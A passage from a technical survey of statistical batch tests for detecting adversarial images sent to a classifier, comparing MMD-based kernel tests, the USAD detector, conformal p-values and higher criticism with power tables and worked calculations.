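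Unlike SAMMD's wild bootstrap, this one pairs each reference input with a query and decides at random whether to swap them. Schrab and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to using a restricted set of permutations. Zhou and colleagues use the same symmetry under swapping to prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α, even for small samples.

But the pairing requires equal sample sizes, so a detector with plenty of reference data must leave much of it unused. A batch of 50 queries leaves 25 for the test, matched with 25 reference inputs, which gives an effective sample size of 12.5. Testing all 50 queries against 1,000 reference inputs would give 47.6.

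Zhou and colleagues reported power by sample size on BLOB, an artificial dataset of small clusters. In their main experiments, MMD-DUAL trained on N pairs and tested on another N, while the tests without a split used all 2N. Assuming the same convention here, the results with ten kernels per method were:

| N | MMD-DUAL | MMD-FUSE | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 15.3% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 45.4% | 34.6% | 27.0% |
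| 150 | 75.0% | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| 200 | 91.5% | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| 250 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

At N = 50, all three tests missed most of the differences, and MMD-FUSE's small lead was well within the variation between runs. From N = 100, training the kernels added more power than splitting the data took away. Power also depended on the initial kernels: when Zhou and colleagues chose the initial scales at random instead of from the pooled distances, power at N = 100 fell to 36.5 per cent for MMD-DUAL and 9.8 per cent for MMD-FUSE. Only MMD-DUAL could improve a poor set of initial kernels by training them.

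Training the kernels also took 1.36 seconds on images of handwritten digits with N = 50, compared with 0.02 seconds for the test itself. A detector that retrained its kernels for every batch would add this kind of delay to each test.

### When the training examples are a mixture

Training a kernel in advance on known attacks avoids splitting the queries. However, those attacks may leave different traces, and a study of machine-generated text suggests that such a mixture can harm training. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained kernels to distinguish human writing from the output of one, two or three language models.

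MMD-D chooses the kernel that maximises MMD²/σ, where σ is the noise of the estimate. With x for human texts and y for machine-generated ones, the squared MMD is

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Maximising it tends to make human texts similar to one another, machine texts similar to one another, and the two groups different. Making machine texts similar causes trouble when they come from several models, because training then has to find features that make quite different styles look alike. The same kernel also scores pairs of human texts, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these features push some human texts away from the rest, so the similarity scores within both groups fluctuate more. In their measurements, the variance of the MMD rose with the number of models and came mainly from the two terms that measure similarity within each group.

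Their method, MMD-MP, drops E[k(y, y′)] during training. It maximises

(E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)])/σ*

where σ* is the noise of the shortened expression. Human texts still have to resemble one another and differ from machine texts, but machine texts no longer have to resemble one another. The test itself uses the full MMD with a permutation test. Without the middle term, the distance between identical distributions would be negative instead of zero, although Zhang and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to performance.

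With 1,000 training paragraphs, average power over the combinations they tested was:

| Language models in training | MMD-D | MMD-MP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Two | 78.8% | 87.2% |
| Three | 67.8% | 81.7% |

The rows involve different models, so the fall from one row to the next may partly reflect which texts were harder to detect. The gap between the two methods is a better guide. It grows from 2 to 14 percentage points, as expected from the explanation. With 3,100 paragraphs, the average gap for two models shrank from 8.4 points to 1.8, so mixed training data seems to do the most harm when there is little of it.

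MMD-MP also did better on texts from language models absent from training, raising power from 32–51 per cent to 60–78 per cent across three such models. A similar improvement would help a detector trained on known attacks catch new ones, but these experiments did not include adversarial images.

The method also addresses only mixtures of different positives, because all the texts on the y side of its training data were machine-generated. If an operator trained the kernel on a batch containing both clean and adversarial images, the remaining term, −2 E[k(x, y)], would also reward the kernel for separating clean queries from clean reference images. No useful kernel can do that, so dropping the middle term would not solve the problem of clean images in the training batch.

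### What a better kernel cannot do

The dilution rule, MMD²(P, Q) = η² MMD²(P, A), holds for every kernel. A better kernel increases MMD(P, A) relative to the noise but doesn't remove the factor η². MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL all use squared-MMD estimates that shrink by this factor, so each still needs about four times as many inputs when the adversarial share is halved.

On BLOB, MMD-DUAL reached 75 per cent power at N = 150, while MMDAgg needed about 200, so better kernels reduced the data needed by about a quarter. Because the required number of inputs is proportional to 1/η², with the same reduction a batch just large enough to reveal a 20 per cent share could reveal a 17 per cent share.

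In principle, a kernel could score all clean inputs as identical and every adversarial input as completely different from them. The noise among clean inputs would then vanish, and a single adversarial input would stand out. But such a kernel would amount to a perfect per-input detector, and even then a small batch could by chance contain no adversarial inputs.

In their 2026 paper on USAD, Zhou and colleagues report that an MMD test on semantic features loses power quickly as batches shrink, even with a carefully tuned kernel. Every test loses power with fewer inputs, so this alone does not show that the kernel is good enough. Their stronger evidence is that clean and adversarial batches had overlapping MMD values but clearly different spreads of features. USAD therefore keeps MMD-DUAL's weighting by correlation but applies it to two other statistics.

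## USAD, a 2026 detector built for small and mixed batches

Zhou and colleagues presented USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) at ICML in 2026. It replaces the MMD on semantic features with the two statistics mentioned earlier, one for the spread of the features and one for their response to added noise. Neither statistic needs training or adversarial examples, so the test can use every query, whereas MMD-DUAL uses half of them to train its kernels.

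### What the MMD tends to miss

An MMD test on semantic features flagged 91 per cent of fully adversarial batches of 100 images, 78 per cent of batches of 50 and 59 per cent of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MMD is insensitive to changes in spread because it measures the distance between averages. They base this on the overlapping MMD values and clearly different spreads already described.

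The MMD compares averages of the kernel's features. With a Gaussian kernel, these averages determine the whole distribution, so any change in spread also changes the MMD. But the effect can be small. In the toy case with 0, 1 and 2 as the reference set, the batch of 4 and 5 had an estimated squared MMD of 0.70. A batch of −2 and 4 has the same mean as the reference set and a much wider spread, but its estimate is only 0.14.

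Zhou and colleagues cite two reasons from earlier research to expect such traces. Attacks push images away from the region where clean images lie, which can spread their features out or bunch them together. Attacked images also tend to lie near one of the classifier's decision boundaries, where a little noise in the input can change the features a lot.

### Variance discrepancy

The variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With ℓ for a Gaussian kernel on semantic features, the spread of a distribution P is

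V(P) = E[ℓ(x, x)] − E[ℓ(x, x′)]

and the statistic is

VD = (V(P) − V(Q))²

An input's similarity to itself is always 1 under this kernel, so V is 1 minus the average similarity of two different inputs. In the toy case, V is 0.583 for the reference set, 0.500 for the batch of 4 and 5, and 0.984 for the batch of −2 and 4. VD is therefore 0.007 for the first batch and 0.16 for the second, even though the first has by far the larger MMD.

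VD compares only two numbers, so it picks up noise in one direction, while the MMD adds up noise from every direction. Tests against the maximum variance discrepancy, an older statistic that compares the complete pattern of variation instead of its total, support this explanation. With 50 images on each side, VD had more power than the older statistic against all four attacks. For the one-step attack FGSM, VD's power was 95.7 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for the older statistic.

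In a mixed batch with adversarial share η, the difference in spread is

V(Q) − V(P) = η[V(A) − V(P) + (1 − η)·MMD²(P, A)]

where A is again the distribution of adversarial inputs. The last term is positive because two groups in different places are more spread out together than either is alone. Mixing therefore helps VD when the attack also widens the spread. If the attack bunches the features together instead, V(A) − V(P) is negative and the terms can cancel. With V(A) − V(P) = −0.1 and MMD²(P, A) = 0.2, they cancel at a share of 50 per cent, and VD would miss such a batch at any size, even though it could detect a share of 20 or 100 per cent.

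### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how the features respond to noise:

1. Make K copies of an input x and add fresh Gaussian noise to each. Zhou and colleagues use 200 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 1/255.
2. Compute the semantic features f of every copy, and reduce them to fewer dimensions.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C(x) of these features. It records how much each feature varies across the copies and which features vary together.
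4. Do this for every reference input and every query, then compute the squared MMD with the matrices in place of the features.

In symbols, with δₖ for the noise added to copy k and f̄ for the average features of the copies,

C(x) = Σ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄)ᵀ / (K − 1)

PCD = E[ρ(C(x), C(x′))] + E[ρ(C(y), C(y′))] − 2 E[ρ(C(x), C(y))]

The kernel ρ measures how similar two matrices are by applying a Gaussian kernel to the differences between their entries or between the entries of their logarithms.

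PCD is an MMD, so in a mixed batch it shrinks with η². A test on VD is equivalent to a two-sided test on the difference V(Q) − V(P), which shrinks roughly with η.

### An experiment that separates the two statistics

To check that VD and PCD measure different things, Zhou and colleagues built an artificial classifier with two inputs and a straight decision boundary. They widened the spread of the queries without moving them closer to the boundary in one series, and moved them closer without changing the spread in the other. Each set contained 50 points, and they averaged the values over 200 repetitions.

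| Change to the queries | VD | PCD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.0000 |
| Spread 0.10 | 0.0617 | 0.0000 |
| Spread 0.40 | 0.2178 | 0.0000 |
| Distance to boundary 0.50 | 0.0030 | 0.0000 |
| Distance to boundary 0.10 | 0.0030 | 0.1206 |
| Distance to boundary 0.02 | 0.0027 | 1.6369 |

Each statistic responded to one change but not the other. But the experiment included no attacks, so it can't show that real attacks cause either change.

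Zhou and colleagues measured the change in spread for CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of only 1/255. It was 0.046 for AutoAttack, 0.070 for Carlini–Wagner (C&W, which searches for a very small change that causes an error), 0.080 for PGD and 0.140 for FGSM. VD's power on batches of 50 rose in the same order, from 26 to 51, 65 and 79 per cent. FGSM images also lay closest to a decision boundary and gave PCD its highest power, though that was only 31 per cent. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only four attacks.

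### How USAD combines them

USAD puts the two estimates into a list t = (VD, PCD) and computes

T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t

where S is the covariance matrix of the two estimates when every input is clean. As in MMD-DUAL, the weighting makes the scales comparable and discounts evidence that the two statistics share. The procedure is:

1. Draw two separate subsets of sizes n and m from a pool of clean images and compute VD and PCD between them. Repeat this many times, and calculate S from the results.
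2. Compute T for the real reference set and batch.
3. Run a permutation test, recomputing VD and PCD for every shuffle but leaving S fixed.

The proof that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α requires S to be independent of the images in the test. An operator should therefore estimate S from clean images outside the reference set.

Unlike MMD-DUAL, USAD can test sets of different sizes, so its permutation test can compare a batch of 50 with 1,000 reference images. It also keeps both statistics in every test, whereas MMD-DUAL drops components whose sign changes between the training half and the test half.

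### Power with 10 to 50 queries

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier and PGD with a budget of 4/255. Every query was adversarial. SAMMD is the 2021 test by Gao and colleagues.

| Test | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 83.2% |
| MMDAgg | 34.2% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 91.2% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
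| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

USAD detected the attack in every batch of ten queries, while the best kernel test missed it in a quarter of them. All of this advantage comes from VD. PCD alone did slightly worse than MMD-FUSE at every batch size up to 40.

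The kernel tests could probably have performed better. Zhou and colleagues restricted MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL to two kernels each, to match the number of statistics in USAD, although these methods normally combine ten or more. The results also vary between experiments. SAMMD flagged 83 per cent of batches here but 56 per cent in another experiment with the same dataset, classifier, attack, budget and batch size. Such variation does not easily explain the large lead of VD and USAD at ten queries, but it does mean that small differences between the other rows are weak evidence.

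Weaker perturbations are harder to detect. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, USAD flagged 99 per cent of fully adversarial batches of 50 at a PGD budget of 4/255, but only 22 per cent at 1/255. SAMMD's rates were 45 and 9 per cent.

### Power in mixed batches

Zhou and colleagues then used the same attack but replaced some of the adversarial images in each batch of 50 with clean ones. The batches in the last column contain only clean images, so that column shows the false-alarm rate.

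| Test | η = 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8% | 62.0% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| MMDAgg (as published) | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 54.8% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| MMD-FUSE (as published) | 90.8% | 68.2% | 33.0% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| MMD-DUAL | 100% | 99.0% | 80.6% | 27.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| PCD | 99.6% | 95.2% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
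| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |

The labels of MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE are probably swapped in this table. For fully adversarial batches of 50, the previous table lists 91.2 per cent for MMDAgg and 100 per cent for MMD-FUSE, while this one lists 100 and 90.8 per cent. The results of a third experiment by Zhou and colleagues match the previous table.

A batch with a 20 per cent adversarial share contains ten adversarial images and 40 clean ones. VD flagged 78 per cent of these batches and USAD 35 per cent, although both flagged every batch of ten adversarial images with no clean ones. The kernel tests flagged between 5 and 10 per cent, hardly more than they flag when all the images are clean.

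The one-score model describes how VD and USAD lose power. Because the spread can change in either direction, the test is two-sided and the formula becomes

power ≈ Φ(ηd√N − 1.96)

If we choose d to match VD's rate of 77.8 per cent at a 20 per cent share, the formula predicts nearly 100 per cent at a 40 per cent share, and the measured rate was 99.8 per cent. If we instead match USAD's 35.0 per cent at a 20 per cent share, the formula predicts 88 per cent at a 40 per cent share, close to the measured 90.0 per cent.

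### Why the combination can do worse than its best part

At a 20 per cent share, PCD adds almost nothing but noise, and USAD needs a higher threshold to allow for it. Suppose VD's evidence is a single normal score z. A test using only z raises an alarm when z² exceeds 3.84. Adding the square of a second, independent score raises the threshold to 5.99. If the second score is only noise, power falls from 77.8 to about 68 per cent.

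That is a much smaller loss than the measured drop to 35 per cent, so something else must contribute. The kernel scale may be one cause, since it was more than three times as large in USAD as in the separate VD test. Changing the scale made almost no difference in another experiment, but that experiment used only fully adversarial batches. The weighting may also contribute, because USAD estimates S from clean images, while the shuffled sets also contain adversarial ones. If PCD fluctuates more in such sets than among clean images, its part of T becomes too large and raises the threshold.

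Adding more statistics to USAD doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Zhou and colleagues added the MMD as a third component, power against PGD fell from 76.9 to 61.1 per cent at a budget of 1/255 and from 77.5 to 69.7 per cent at 2/255. They had seen the same effect with a weak kernel in their 2025 paper on MMD-DUAL.

The reason to combine the statistics is that nobody knows in advance which trace an attack will leave. The next table compares them on fully adversarial batches of 50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. WideResNet-28 is a wider residual network than ResNet-18, ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, and the basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start.

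| Classifier and dataset | Attack | VD | PCD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 32.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | BIM | 73.7% | 61.3% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FGSM | 51.6% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | FGSM | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who chose VD based on the ResNet-18 results would have missed two-thirds of the PGD batches on WideResNet-28. USAD matched or beat the better of its two parts in every row.

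The size of USAD's gain over VD on ResNet-18 is less certain. Against PGD with a budget of 2/255, USAD scored 92.5 per cent and VD 68.7 per cent in one experiment, but they scored 77.9 and 77.7 per cent in another. In the second experiment, USAD was slightly better than a plain sum of the two standardised statistics, which scored 75.5 per cent.

For mixed batches, it might be simpler and more effective to run VD and PCD as separate tests, each at a level of 2.5 per cent, and flag the batch if either test rejects. The overall false-alarm rate would still be at most 5 per cent. In the one-score model, VD's detection rate would fall only from 77.8 per cent to about 69 per cent, because noise in PCD could no longer affect VD's threshold.

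### Very low adversarial shares

Another experiment tested batches in which at most 10 per cent of the images were adversarial. It used a stronger attack, PGD with a budget of 8/255, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the previous mixed-batch table. The reference set had 100 images throughout.

| Adversarial share | Test | m = 50 | m = 100 | m = 200 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
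| 10% | USAD | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 10% | MMD-DUAL | 18.9% | 31.1% | 37.8% | 51.1% | 57.8% |
| 5% | USAD | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 5% | MMD-DUAL | 5.6% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| 2% | USAD | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 2% | MMD-DUAL | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | USAD | 4.4% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 1% | MMD-DUAL | 4.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

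SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE never flagged more than 8 per cent of batches, even when 10 per cent of the inputs in a batch were adversarial. When the adversarial share was 1 or 2 per cent, every method flagged batches at close to its false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues describe 500 tests per entry, but all the figures for MMD-DUAL are multiples of 1/90, which suggests they ran only 90 tests per entry for that method. With so few tests, a true rate of 5 per cent can easily be measured as 1 or 10 per cent.

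The small reference set explains much of the weakness at low adversarial shares. With n = 100, the effective sample size rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000. If d is chosen to match USAD's 65 per cent detection rate for a batch of 50 at a 10 per cent share, the two-sided formula predicts 97 per cent for a batch of 1,000 at the same share, close to the measured 96.1. For the larger batch at a 2 per cent share, it predicts 12 per cent, close to the measured 11.1, but at a 5 per cent share it predicts 49 per cent, well above the measured 39.6.

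With 10,000 reference images, the effective sample size for 1,000 queries would be 909. The formula then gives about 69 per cent power at a 2 per cent share and 23 per cent power at a 1 per cent share. These rough extrapolations suggest that USAD could perform better in a service with plenty of stored clean data than it did in the experiment.

### Detection rates under adaptive attacks

Zhou and colleagues also tested each detector against a version of PGD that accounts for the detector's statistic. The budget was 4/255, and every query was adversarial.

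| Detector under its own adaptive attack | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD's detection rate, which was 100 per cent on ordinary PGD, dropped to 18.6 per cent at ten queries. PCD's rate fell less at that size, from 48.6 to 38.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread more easily than the sensitivity to noise.

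USAD's rate at ten queries is more than twice that of either part alone. The combination may be harder to evade, or the attack on it may have been less effective. Iterative attacks in these experiments ran for only five steps, which is few in which to balance several aims at once.

USAD did worse against a longer adaptive attack, a 200-step version of C&W. It flagged 44.8 per cent of batches of 50, while PCD flagged 41.5 per cent. PFD, a per-input detector, caught none of the adversarial images made to evade it. USAD's drop may be partly due to the small size of the perturbations, which averaged 0.072 in Euclidean distance. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 4/255 would give a distance of 0.87. Smaller changes probably leave weaker traces even when the attacker ignores the detector.

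Attackers can also weaken distributional tests by crafting inputs jointly. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues address this threat in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*.

### Running cost and access to the classifier

VD adds almost no work, because the classifier computes the semantic features anyway. A VD test with 50 images on each side took 0.016 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 seconds on ImageNet. USAD took 0.132 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.772 seconds on ImageNet, mostly because of PCD.

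These times are short for a single batch, but using PCD to monitor all traffic permanently would multiply the classifier's workload by about 200, because it would have to process 200 noisy copies of each query. The operator can process the reference images once and store the results. Halving the number of copies to 100 left PCD's power on ten queries unchanged at 50 per cent and cut the total time per test from 0.64 to 0.37 seconds. With 50 copies, power fell to 35 per cent.

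Both statistics also require the classifier's internal features, which are available to a company that runs its own model. Customers who buy predictions from another provider usually receive only labels or confidence scores.

### Harmless shifts and closeness testing

Zhou and colleagues measured the response to a harmless shift using clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that imitates CIFAR-10. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.8 per cent of batches and VD flagged 9.8 per cent, compared with the intended 5 per cent. They ran this experiment on each statistic separately, but not on USAD.

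This shift is mild, and the batches were small. In the two-sided one-score model, a shift that produces a false-alarm rate of 9.8 per cent at these sizes would produce about 70 per cent with 1,000 images on each side. Biggs and colleagues measured power on this same shift, and MMD-FUSE nearly always detected it with about 2,000 images from each set.

Raising the threshold reduces these alarms. When Zhou and colleagues set it so that only 1 per cent of CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it, PCD still detected 99.6 per cent of fully adversarial PGD batches and VD detected 99.9 per cent. But for batches that are only 20 per cent adversarial, this threshold would lower VD's power from 78 to about 40 per cent under the one-score model, if the noise was the same as in the mixed-batch experiment.

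Zhou and colleagues see this as a step towards closeness testing, which replaces the null hypothesis P = Q with

distance(P, Q) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest shift that the operator considers acceptable. An alarm then means that the batch is further from the reference data than τ, and its absence means only that the test has found no evidence of a larger shift.

This change rules out the ordinary permutation test, which relies on P = Q. If P and Q may differ by up to τ, the labels "reference" and "query" carry information even when the null hypothesis is true, and the shuffled values no longer show what an acceptable batch looks like. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* therefore uses the threshold

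τ + 1.645·σ/√m

for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, with m inputs on each side and σ/√m as the standard error of the estimated distance. The guarantee relies on a normal approximation, so it holds only for large samples and may be poor for 50 queries.

The distance in that test is a rescaled MMD. For a Gaussian kernel it equals

MMD²(P, Q)/(2 + V(P) + V(Q))

where V is the same spread that VD compares. A given MMD therefore counts for more when both distributions are compact. If the squared MMD is 0.1, the distance is 0.026 when both spreads are 0.9 and 0.038 when both are 0.3. The reason for the rescaling is that pairs of distributions with the same MMD were easier to tell apart in small samples when they were compact.

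To choose τ, the operator can measure the distance between two datasets known to differ harmlessly, such as the reference set and an earlier season's traffic. If no such pair exists, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* suggests adding increasing amounts of random noise to clean data and using the largest amount that still seems negligible. In an experiment with 150 images per sample, the test compared variants of ImageNet without labels. A classifier lost more accuracy on the variants that the test found to be further from the original.

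A tolerance also increases the number of inputs the test needs. The number that guarantees a given power grows with 1/(distance − τ)², so detecting an attack just beyond the tolerance takes a very large batch. Mixing makes this worse because the distance, measured as squared MMD, shrinks with the square of the adversarial share, η. If fully adversarial traffic is at a distance of 10τ from the reference data, traffic with an adversarial share below about 32 per cent falls within the tolerance, and a larger batch won't help to detect it.

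## Scoring each input first and pooling the scores

Any test on averages will struggle to detect two adversarial images in a batch of 100, even if both are extreme outliers, because the 98 clean images dilute the shift. Suppose that, in the one-score model, each adversarial image scores four standard deviations above the clean mean, a level that about one clean input in 30,000 reaches. Together they raise the batch average by 0.08, less than its standard deviation of 0.1, so a test on the average flags the batch only 20 per cent of the time. A test on the highest score, with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, flags it 95 per cent of the time.

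A detector can use such outliers by scoring each query separately, converting each score into a p-value, and combining the p-values into one decision about the batch. Any per-input detector can supply the scores.

### Conformal p-values

Let s be a score that is high for suspicious inputs, and let x₁ to xₙ be clean inputs set aside for calibration. The conformal p-value of a query y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(y)) / (n + 1)

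If four of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the query, the p-value is 5/100. This calculation is the permutation test for a batch of one, with every possible split counted once, so a clean query gets a p-value of 5 per cent or lower at most 5 per cent of the time.

*ConfHit* (2026), which applies the idea to generative design, traces it to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2005 and gives two conditions. The calibration inputs and the query must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the score must not have been trained on the calibration inputs. The score can be any function, and a bad one reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

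### Fisher's method and Bonferroni

Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all m queries:

F = −2 Σ ln pⱼ

If every query is clean and the p-values are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For 100 queries, F averages 200 and exceeds 234 about 5 per cent of the time.

The Bonferroni method uses only the smallest p-value and flags the batch if it is at most α/m. Each clean query's p-value has at most an α/m chance of being that low, so the chance of flagging a clean batch is at most α. For 100 queries and α = 5 per cent, the limit is 0.0005. With n calibration inputs, a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the test needs at least 1,999 of them. With fewer, it can never flag a batch, however strange a query is. A batch of 1,000 queries needs at least 19,999.

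With exactly 1,999 calibration inputs, a query has to outscore all of them. The highest of 1,999 clean scores varies a good deal by chance, which lowers the power in the opening example from 95 to about 90 per cent.

The next table compares three tests on batches of 100 in the one-score model, assuming exact p-values. The Fisher figures are approximate.

| Adversarial inputs | Shift of each | Test on the average | Fisher | Bonferroni |
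|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 58% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 74% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 91% | 86% | 13% |

Bonferroni works best when a few inputs shift a lot and is nearly useless when many shift a little. Fisher's method is a compromise. Its logarithm gives extreme scores extra weight, so it does better than the plain average in the first two rows and only slightly worse in the third.

### Higher criticism

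In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied a test for cases in between, where the outliers are too few to move the average and too weak to stand out individually. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

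Tukey's statistic compares the number of significant results with the number expected. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest value. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎, it is

HC = max √m · (i/m − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where i runs up to a fixed fraction of m, such as half.

Suppose that six of 100 queries have p-values between 0.012 and 0.015 and the others look like ordinary clean inputs. Bonferroni finds nothing, because no p-value is near 0.0005. Fisher's F would typically be about 228, below its threshold of 234. But chance alone would put only 1.5 p-values at or below 0.015, and with i = 6 the formula gives

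10 × (0.06 − 0.015) / √(0.015 × 0.985) = 3.7

Donoho and Jin's approximation for moderate samples puts the 5 per cent threshold at about 3.2, so higher criticism flags this batch.

That threshold belongs to a variant that takes the maximum only over p-values above 1/m. In the original version, the smallest p-value of an entirely clean batch often produces a large value by itself. The chance that this value exceeds t is about 1/t², so the original version needs a higher threshold. The variant avoids this problem but is a poor choice for the opening example, because it ignores how far below 0.01 a p-value lies, and two p-values below 0.01 among 100 are not unusual.

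### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also describe which sparse attacks any test can detect in very large batches. In the notation used here, they set

η = m^(−β) and d = √(2r·ln m)

where d is the shift of each adversarial score in standard deviations. A larger β means fewer adversarial inputs, and a larger r means a stronger shift. As m grows, reliable detection is possible if r is above a boundary and impossible if it is below. The boundary is

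- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary and does not need β or r as inputs. Bonferroni's boundary is given by the second formula over the whole range, so it matches the higher criticism boundary only when β is at least 3/4. Fisher's method fails for every β above 1/2 when the shift is no larger than √(2 ln m), which is about 3.0 for 100 queries.

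Since ηm = m^(1−β), these exponents can be restated as numbers of adversarial inputs. A test on the average score works when a batch contains well over √m adversarial inputs. Between the fourth root of m and √m, higher criticism can detect weaker shifts than Bonferroni can. Below the fourth root, the highest score alone is enough. The middle range is about 3 to 10 adversarial inputs for a batch of 100, and 10 to 100 for a batch of 10,000.

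The advantage comes from counting scores above the right cut-off. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin mixed 1,000 outliers with a shift of 2.04 into a million scores. Half the outliers lie above 2.04, but so do about 21,000 clean scores, so the excess is only 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.07, twice the shift, there are about 23 clean scores and 21 outliers, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. The best cut-off is twice the shift whenever r is below 1/4, and higher criticism searches for the best cut-off automatically.

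The boundary is at best a rough guide for realistic batches. With two adversarial inputs in 100, β is 0.85 and the boundary corresponds to a shift of 1.9 standard deviations. At that shift, Bonferroni would flag only about 19 per cent of batches. With ten adversarial inputs in 1,000, the boundaries for higher criticism and Bonferroni are 1.52 and 1.57 standard deviations, a difference too small to matter. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample size becomes enormous near the boundary, and leave open whether the theory describes small samples.

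### A shared calibration set

All the p-values in a batch are computed from the same calibration inputs. If those happen to score low, every query looks more suspicious than it should, so the p-values are not independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that with n calibration inputs, the correlation between the p-values of two clean queries is 1/(n + 2), and that applying the same transformation to both, such as a logarithm, does not change it.

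For 1,999 calibration inputs that is only 0.0005, but Fisher's method adds up m terms and the correlations accumulate. In large samples, a test meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a rate of

1 − Φ(1.645/√(1 + m/n))

For 100 queries and 1,999 calibration inputs, this is 5.4 per cent. It rises to 12 per cent with equal numbers of each and 20.5 per cent with three queries per calibration input. The same factor, 1 + m/n, makes the effective sample size smaller than m. Bates and colleagues correct the test by dividing the distance between F and its expected value, 2m, by √(1 + m/n).

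Bonferroni needs no correction, because it doesn't require independence. For higher criticism, an operator can simulate the threshold by repeatedly drawing n + m random numbers, treating the first n as calibration scores and computing the statistic. This works because the ranks of clean inputs don't depend on how the scores are distributed.

As with a fixed reference set, these guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets, and an unlucky set keeps the false-alarm rate too high. With batches of 100, one calibration set in ten gives Bonferroni a false-alarm rate of at least 11 per cent if the sets contain 1,999 inputs, and at least 7 per cent if they contain 19,999. Bates and colleagues give an adjustment that makes the p-values valid for a chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it also makes them larger. If that fraction is 90 per cent, getting a p-value as low as 0.0005 requires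 about 9,200 calibration inputs instead of 1,999.

### EPS-AD: a score from a diffusion model

The power of all these methods depends on a score that places adversarial inputs far from clean ones. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds such a score, called EPS-AD, from a diffusion model. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this, it estimates the direction in which to change a noisy image's pixels to make the image more probable. This direction is the gradient of the log-density. Specialists call it the "score", but "gradient" is clearer here.

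EPS-AD works as follows:

1. Add noise to the query at several levels, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
2. Let a pretrained diffusion model estimate the gradient at each level, and average the results. This gives S(y), a list of numbers as long as the image.
3. Do the same for a set of clean images.
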